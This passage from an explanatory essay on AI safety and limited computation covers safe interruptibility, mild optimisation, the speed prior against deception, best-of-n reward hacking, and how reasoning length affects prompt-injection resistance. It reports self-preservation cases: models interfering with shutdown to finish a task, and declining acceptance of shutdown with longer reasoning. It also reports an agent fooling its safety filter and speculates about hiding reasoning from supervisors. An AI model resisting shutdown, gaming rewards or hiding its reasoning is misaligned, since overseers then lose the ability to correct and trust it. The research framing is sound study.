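| Value assuming the agent's own next choice (modified Sarsa) | No | No |
| Value given the action actually taken (ordinary Sarsa) | Yes | No |
| Total reward, however it comes about (evolution strategies) | Yes | Yes |

Langlois and Everitt illustrate the problem with an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter meant to block its dangerous actions. They also point out that an agent that ignores every change to its actions will not learn to avoid damaging itself. A designer may want a robot to ignore the operator's button but still take a broken arm into account.

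Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model directly towards whatever earned more reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy gradient and Sarsa among the methods that need modification to be safely interruptible, so the theorem about Q-learning does not show that these models are safe to interrupt. A model could still not resist interruption, for instance because nobody interrupted it in training or because its training taught it to comply. In some experiments, language models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, though the results depend heavily on their instructions.

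### How much an agent loses by being stopped

Anytime design bears on safe interruptibility because it affects how much an agent loses when it is stopped. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose an agent's answer is worth 1, and one more step of thinking would raise it to 1.1. An anytime algorithm stopped during that step still has the answer worth 1, so it loses 0.1. A contract algorithm has no usable answer until the step is complete, so it loses 1.1.

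If the agent expects a 20 per cent chance of being stopped, it would gain 0.22 on average by preventing the stop with the contract algorithm and 0.02 with the anytime algorithm. If disabling the switch took effort worth 0.05, it would be worthwhile only with the contract algorithm. The doubling schedule lies between the two. With Horvitz and Breese's profile, an agent stopped just before the end of the 16-second run loses the difference between a 16-second and an 8-second answer, which is 0.25. For the 64-second run, it loses 0.04. The loss shrinks as the answers improve, and an agent loses nothing by being stopped once further thinking is no longer worthwhile.

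So anytime design reduces the agent's stake in not being stopped, but there are several reasons why it may do little for a real agent:

- **Later tasks.** The sum covers a single answer. If a shutdown also cost the agent 100 later tasks worth 1 each, its stake would be 100.1 with the anytime algorithm and 101.1 with the contract algorithm, a difference of 1 per cent. A pause that lets the agent resume its work would reduce the stake far more.
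- **Credit for partial work.** The agent keeps the value of its present answer only if its reward says so. If training rewards only finished tasks, an interrupted agent gets nothing, and its stake is 1.1 however useful the answer is to the operator.
- **Unfinished actions.** An agent that has moved half the records from one database to another can leave both unusable if it stops there, even if its planning is perfectly anytime. It would have to act in small steps that each leave the system in working order.
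- **The learning rule.** An agent that meets Orseau and Armstrong's conditions ignores its stake, whether this is 0.1 or 1.1. An agent in the off-switch game might accept even a large loss if it took the stop as good evidence that its plan was harmful.

The argument is stronger when applied to the operator who can stop the agent, because it then requires no assumption about the agent's motives. Suppose the operator sees a 5 per cent chance that the agent is about to do damage worth 10, an expected loss of 0.5. Stopping the anytime agent gives up 0.1, so the operator should stop it, but stopping the agent with the contract algorithm would give up 1.1, so the operator would have reason to let it run.

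## Is an agent with limited deliberation safer?

An operator who can stop an agent at any time can also keep its deliberation short from the start. This saves computing power, and some alignment researchers have argued that it also makes the agent safer. To assess that claim, we first need to know the best a limited agent can do.

### The best program for a given machine

No chess program can always find the best move, because its clock would run out first. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), therefore ask for the best program instead of the best move. If V(*l*, M, **E**) is the expected utility of running program *l* on machine M in a set of environments **E**, a program is bounded optimal when it is

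*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax V(*l*, M, **E**), taken over all programs *l* that M can run

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of different programs. At least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess, even if nobody knows which one.

In one of their examples, an agent has three procedures for choosing an action. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is always at 10 seconds, the best program runs the slowest procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in those 10 seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time only 30 per cent of the time and averages 0.21. The 5-second procedure averages 0.25, and no other program does better.

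Neither of these programs calculates the value of a computation as it runs. The designer compares whole programs in advance, and any time a program spends deciding what to compute counts against it. This avoids the endless regress of thinking about how much to think. But as the computer scientist Sanmay Das points out, the designer has to know which problems the agent will face, and finding the best program for them is usually intractable.

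Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program *l* meets it if there is some constant *k* such that, for every other program *l*′ and every sufficiently high level of complexity *n*,

V\*(*l*, *k*M, *n*, **E**) ≥ V\*(*l*′, M, *n*, **E**)

Here V\* is the worst result in any environment of complexity *n*, and *k*M is a machine *k* times as fast as M. The program would match any rival if its machine were faster by a fixed factor. One way to build such a program without knowing the deadline is to run the best programs for successively longer deadlines, following the doubling schedule used for contract algorithms. This again requires a machine four times as fast.

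Both standards depend on the utility function, which Russell and Subramanian treat as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the program need not represent it. Suppose a company scores database clean-ups by the disk space they free. On a slow machine, the bounded-optimal program might delete only temporary files. On a faster one, it might discover that customers' records take up more space and delete those too. Both programs are optimal by the company's measure, and the slow machine prevented the harm only because its program could not find the harmful plan.

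### Does a cost on thinking make plans milder?

That kind of protection might be worth creating deliberately. Suppose an agent draws plans at random, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each draw costs *c*. If its best plan so far scores *u*, the next draw beats it with probability 1 − *u*, and by (1 − *u*)/2 on average when it does. Another draw is therefore worth (1 − *u*)<sup>2</sup>/2, and the agent should stop once

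*u* > 1 − √(2*c*)

When the penalty for thinking is *c* = 0.02, the agent accepts the first plan that scores above 0.8. It is still maximising its expected score minus the penalty, but it behaves like a satisficer, which takes any option that is good enough. Advocates of this approach also hope that the agent would keep behaving this way, since an agent that already maximises its own utility has no reason to rewrite itself.

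Mildness helps if the score is most wrong at the very top. Suppose one plan in a thousand is harmful, and the harmful plans have the highest scores of all because they exploit a flaw in the scoring:

| Cost of a draw | Accepts plans scoring above | Average number of draws | Chance of choosing a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 10% |
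| 0.0000005 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 100% |

The table also illustrates an objection. If the cost is the market price of computing, the protection weakens as computing gets cheaper or tasks become more valuable, because the cost then matters less relative to the value of the task.

One proposal would penalize the agent for every bit that its machine flips, at a rate that starts very low and rises steeply. The steep rise would limit how much longer the agent deliberates when it believes the stakes are high. With a flat penalty, an agent that believes its task matters a thousand times as much may think up to a thousand times as long. If the penalty doubles with each computation, the same belief leads to only about ten more computations. The penalty is intended as one of many safeguards to keep a limited system limited.

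The agent could also avoid the penalty for computation by delegating. It might pass the thinking to another program, or build a copy of itself that has no such penalty. A designer would have to penalize the agent for all the computation it causes, but presumably not for the thinking that people do after reading its report, and it is hard to specify which computation should count.

Advocates reply that even a badly specified charge would be partly protected from exploitation, because an agent that takes the first adequate plan is less likely to search long enough to find the loophole. But this protection lasts only if the agent misses the loophole on every task. With a 1 per cent chance of finding it on each task, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of finding it within 100 tasks. After that, it can deliberate without incurring the charge and is no longer mild. Avoiding only part of the charge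 also adds to the risk, because the agent can then search harder for ways to avoid the rest.

Training with a heavy penalty on computation could also produce an agent that relies on memorised shortcuts and fails when its circumstances change. Looking up stored answers is the fastest way to answer familiar questions, but it doesn't work for unfamiliar ones. Working out how the questions arise carries over to new cases but takes far more computation, so the penalty discourages it.

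On the other hand, a penalty on computation might make an agent easier to switch off. Once the penalty for further computation exceeds what the agent could gain from it, the agent does best by computing as little as possible, which could include shutting itself down. This works only for tasks that end.

### Would a deceptive program be slower?

A built-in preference for fast programs, known as a speed prior, might also make training select against deception. Suppose a program has a goal of its own and does its tasks well only because it expects its trainers to change it if it doesn't. Before doing a task, it has to work out what the trainers want and why it should comply. A program that simply does the task skips those steps. This suggests the conjecture that, among programs that do a set of tasks equally well, the fastest is not deceptive unless the tasks themselves require deception.

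The main objection is that a preference for fast programs may not carry over to the methods those programs use internally. If the tasks vary enough, the fastest program overall may be one that searches for a method to suit each task. That search may favour methods that are simple to describe, and a simple method can be deceptive even if it is slow. Researchers have sketched a proof that, under certain assumptions, one can construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

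How the designer measures speed also matters. If every task has a limit of 1,000 steps, a task that needs only 100 leaves 900 for scheming. Penalising the average number of steps leaves fewer to spare. But a program with a memory could plan its deception once and reuse the plan, which spreads the planning steps over many tasks.

These claims rest on argument rather than experiment, and penalties on the length of a language model's reasoning don't test them. Such penalties apply to written tokens, while the network does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whatever problem it is working on. A model could respond by doing some of its reasoning without writing it down, which would prevent a supervisor from reading it.

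Some researchers would rather state safety properties directly as functions of an agent's resources. They might prove, for example, that as an agent gains computing power, it becomes less certain about what people value and acts more cautiously until it has had more training. The reasoning is that a more powerful agent would use larger models of the world and consider more hypotheses about what people want, so it would need more evidence to choose among them. The same reasoning is the reply to the objection that extra power should not make safety harder to achieve, because an agent can always leave it unused.

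### How choosing the best answer can make it worse

Researchers can already describe how risk grows with computation in one simple kind of search, best-of-*n* sampling. A model writes *n* answers, and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and used the smaller ones to choose the answers. As *n* grew, the small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score first rose and then fell.

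They measured the strength of the selection by how far it shifts the distribution of answers away from the model's usual ones. The standard formula for this shift, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The result is 1.84 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, true quality relative to an unselected answer was close to

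*d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. So if quality peaked at 16 samples, the benefit would be gone at about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The KL formula is an upper limit on the true shift, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes it. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which a model has only two equally likely answers. Selection can at most pick the same answer every time, so the true shift never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many samples the program draws, while the formula grows without limit.

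*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of training data. If a reward model learned from M comparisons and the KL budget is K, performance grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more search is useless without more data, and each further nat of useful search takes nearly three times as many comparisons.

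In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the decline to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under common conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as *n* grows or reverses direction exactly once. A designer who can measure true quality on some examples can therefore look for the turning point and stop increasing *n* there.

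Where it turns depends mainly on the most extreme scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of each group follow a bell curve, with means μ<sub>c</sub> and μ<sub>w</sub> and standard deviations σ<sub>c</sub> and σ<sub>w</sub>. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the wrong ones catch up at roughly

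*n*\* = exp((μ<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>w</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / 2(σ<sub>w</sub> − σ<sub>c</sub>)<sup>2</sup>)

If correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1, the crossover is at about 270,000 samples when the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.2. The crossover drops to 260 samples when the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.3, and to 7 when it is 1.5. Far enough beyond the crossover, the program almost always picks a wrong answer. A reward model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much search it can support.

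Yano and colleagues propose estimating the two curves from the scores alone and stopping sampling before the crossover. Their method assumes that the group with the higher average score is the correct one, so it would fail if the reward model gave wrong answers higher scores on average. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead corrects the scores pessimistically. On GSM8K, the accuracy of this method kept rising with *n*, while that of ordinary best-of-*n* rose and then fell.

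### Searching past a safety filter

Discarding unsafe candidates before ranking the rest may not solve this problem, as Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers are unsafe but pass the filter, and the reward model scores them above every safe answer. The program then returns an unsafe answer whenever it draws at least one of them, which happens 63 per cent of the time with 100 samples and 99 per cent with 500. Even if only one answer in 10,000 is of this kind, so that the filter could be almost perfect on average, 30,000 samples bring the chance to 95 per cent.

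This is the worst case, since a reward model may not favour the unsafe answers. Wachi and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for any number of samples, provided the program does not concentrate too heavily on the top scores. If κ is the unsafe share of the answers that pass the filter, the chance of returning an unsafe one is at most

κ + √((C − 1) κ(1 − κ))

C measures how far the program departs from picking at random among the answers that pass, with random picking giving C = 1. If κ is 1 per cent and C is 2, which is about as selective as taking the best of three or four, the chance is at most 11 per cent. This safety guarantee doesn't depend on the amount of computation, but it can't bring the risk to zero, and it covers only independent samples, not tree search.

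*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the robot's control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A second simulation, the verifier, predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the verifier, such as misplacing objects by about 10 centimetres or making the arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

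| Tasks and verifier | Candidates | Safe completion (per cent) | Safety violations (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 tasks, perfect verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8 → 49.8 | 10.3 → 4.5 |
| All 60 tasks, faulty verifiers | 1 → 75 | 43.8 → 47.0 | 10.3 → 9.1 |
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82 → 70 | 10 → 18 |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60 → 20 | 40 → 80 |

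Khattar and colleagues selected the last two rows because they show the problem clearly. The banana figures come from only ten attempts each. Across all the tasks, more search did no harm even with faulty verifiers, although the drop in violations is small enough to be due to chance. But the verifiers' errors canceled most of the safety benefit that a perfect verifier would have brought.

When the program considered only movements that the verifier predicted to be safe, the number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75, in the same situations. With more candidates, the program found more movements that the verifier wrongly predicted to be safe, and no rule that uses only the verifier's predictions can remove those.

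It helped more to have the program draw a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. With 75 candidates and a verifier that made the arm too weak, this raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent and cut violations from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. The robot did as much thinking as before, so a designer can get milder choices without making an agent think less. However, the best setting depended on the type of error.

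### When longer reasoning goes wrong

More thinking can lead to worse answers even when a model writes one long trace instead of picking the top score from a list. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks where this happens. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning got longer. DeepSeek R1 answered each question five times. With five distracting statements, its shortest answers were right about 70 per cent of the time and its longest about 30 per cent.

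The DeepSeek figures don't prove that length causes the errors, since a model may write more when it is having trouble with a problem. The evidence from Claude is better because the researchers set its reasoning budget themselves. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. A few worked examples largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose such a decline and found none on standard arithmetic tests, so we can't infer from their results how common it is.

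*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which only wastes tokens, from harmful overthinking, which makes the answer worse. A penalty on token use reduces verbose overthinking directly, but it prevents harmful overthinking only if it happens to stop the model before the mistake.

Gema and colleagues also asked models about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent. For OpenAI's o3, the share rose from 72 to 76 per cent, and for DeepSeek R1 it hardly changed. Results on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy. These 2025 models were answering multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show that any of them would resist a shutdown. But they are a good reason to run safety tests at several lengths of reasoning, because a model that looks safe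 with little reasoning may answer differently with more.

Reasoning can also improve a model's conduct. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models moral dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. Reasoning made the models more honest across several model families and sizes, whereas people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. The content of the reasoning often predicted the final choice poorly. Rewording the question or sampling again was more likely to change a deceptive answer than an honest one. Yuan and colleagues suggest that generating more text gives a model more chances to return to its honest default. If so, the benefit depends on whether training has made honesty the default.

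### Does thinking help a model resist attack?

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's o1 models became harder to manipulate when they reasoned for longer. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it looked up a fact on a web page that contained planted instructions. In many of the tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, even though the researchers had not trained the models against the attacks.

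The exception was requests for harmful information. Attackers could often find a wording that made it unclear whether an answer would break the rules, and more reasoning did not resolve the ambiguity. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, for whom more time may help in applying a clear law but can't make a vague law clear. They also describe an attack that tries to make the model think less, so a limit on thinking could have some of the same effect as the attack.

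In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 open models. When QwQ-32B's reasoning budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions it ignored rose from about 35 to 75 per cent. It also became better at keeping a secret contained in its instructions. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed in any of the models.

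The result reverses if the attacker can read the reasoning. For this case, Wu and colleagues counted any unsafe text in the trace as a failure, even if the final answer was safe. By this measure, one 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90 per cent to below 20 as its reasoning grew longer. Some decline is inevitable, because a longer trace has more chances to fail. If each token had a one in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, a trace of 100 tokens would reveal it about 1 per cent of the time and a trace of 16,000 tokens about 80 per cent. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A password leaked anywhere in a readable trace does harm. So does a tool call the model makes while reasoning, even if nobody else can read the trace.

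Reasoning makes some models more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 models of three sizes. One set of attacks succeeded less often as the reasoning got shorter, and least often with reasoning turned off. On a harder set, shortening the reasoning made little difference until almost none was left.

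The models' earlier training may explain part of this disagreement. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra computation increases resistance to attacks most in models that are already robust. It proposes that reasoning helps a model apply its safety instructions when an attack resembles its training data. A model that never learned to apply such instructions would gain little from extra computation, and could use it to work out how to comply with the attacker.

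### Fewer candidates or fewer checks?

An agent can use extra computation to generate more candidate plans and choose the highest-scoring one, or to check a plan against something the score leaves out. It chooses a milder plan when it generates fewer candidates, but reducing the computation for checks makes it act on an unchecked plan.

Suppose 1 per cent of the scripts an agent might write for a database would delete needed records, and these scripts always get the highest scores. If the agent writes one script and runs it, the risk of deletion is 1 per cent. If it writes ten and runs the highest-scoring one, the risk is 9.6 per cent. Now suppose it first tests each script on a copy of the database and discards any that prove harmful, which catches nine in ten of the harmful ones. The risk falls to 0.1 per cent with one script and to about 1 per cent with ten, the same as running one untested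 script. Dropping the tests to save computation would make the agent about ten times as dangerous in either case, while writing fewer scripts would make it safer.

The tests help because they provide information that the score lacks. If the agent only ran the same reward model again, it would repeat the same mistakes, as Khattar and colleagues' robot did when it relied on the verifier's own predictions of safety. Similarly, more reasoning helped Zaremba and colleagues' models when they had a clear rule to check against.

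A uniform penalty per token doesn't distinguish between these two uses. An agent under pressure may drop the checks first, like the model that wrote 1/105 instead of 1/115 when told to hurry. A designer could instead cap the number of candidates and reserve a separate budget that the agent can use only for checks.

This advice assumes that the agent's goal is roughly right. An agent with a harmful goal would use the extra checks to find and fix flaws in its plan, so limiting all of its thinking would make it less dangerous. If the designer doesn't know which kind of goal the agent has, someone other than the agent should run the checks.
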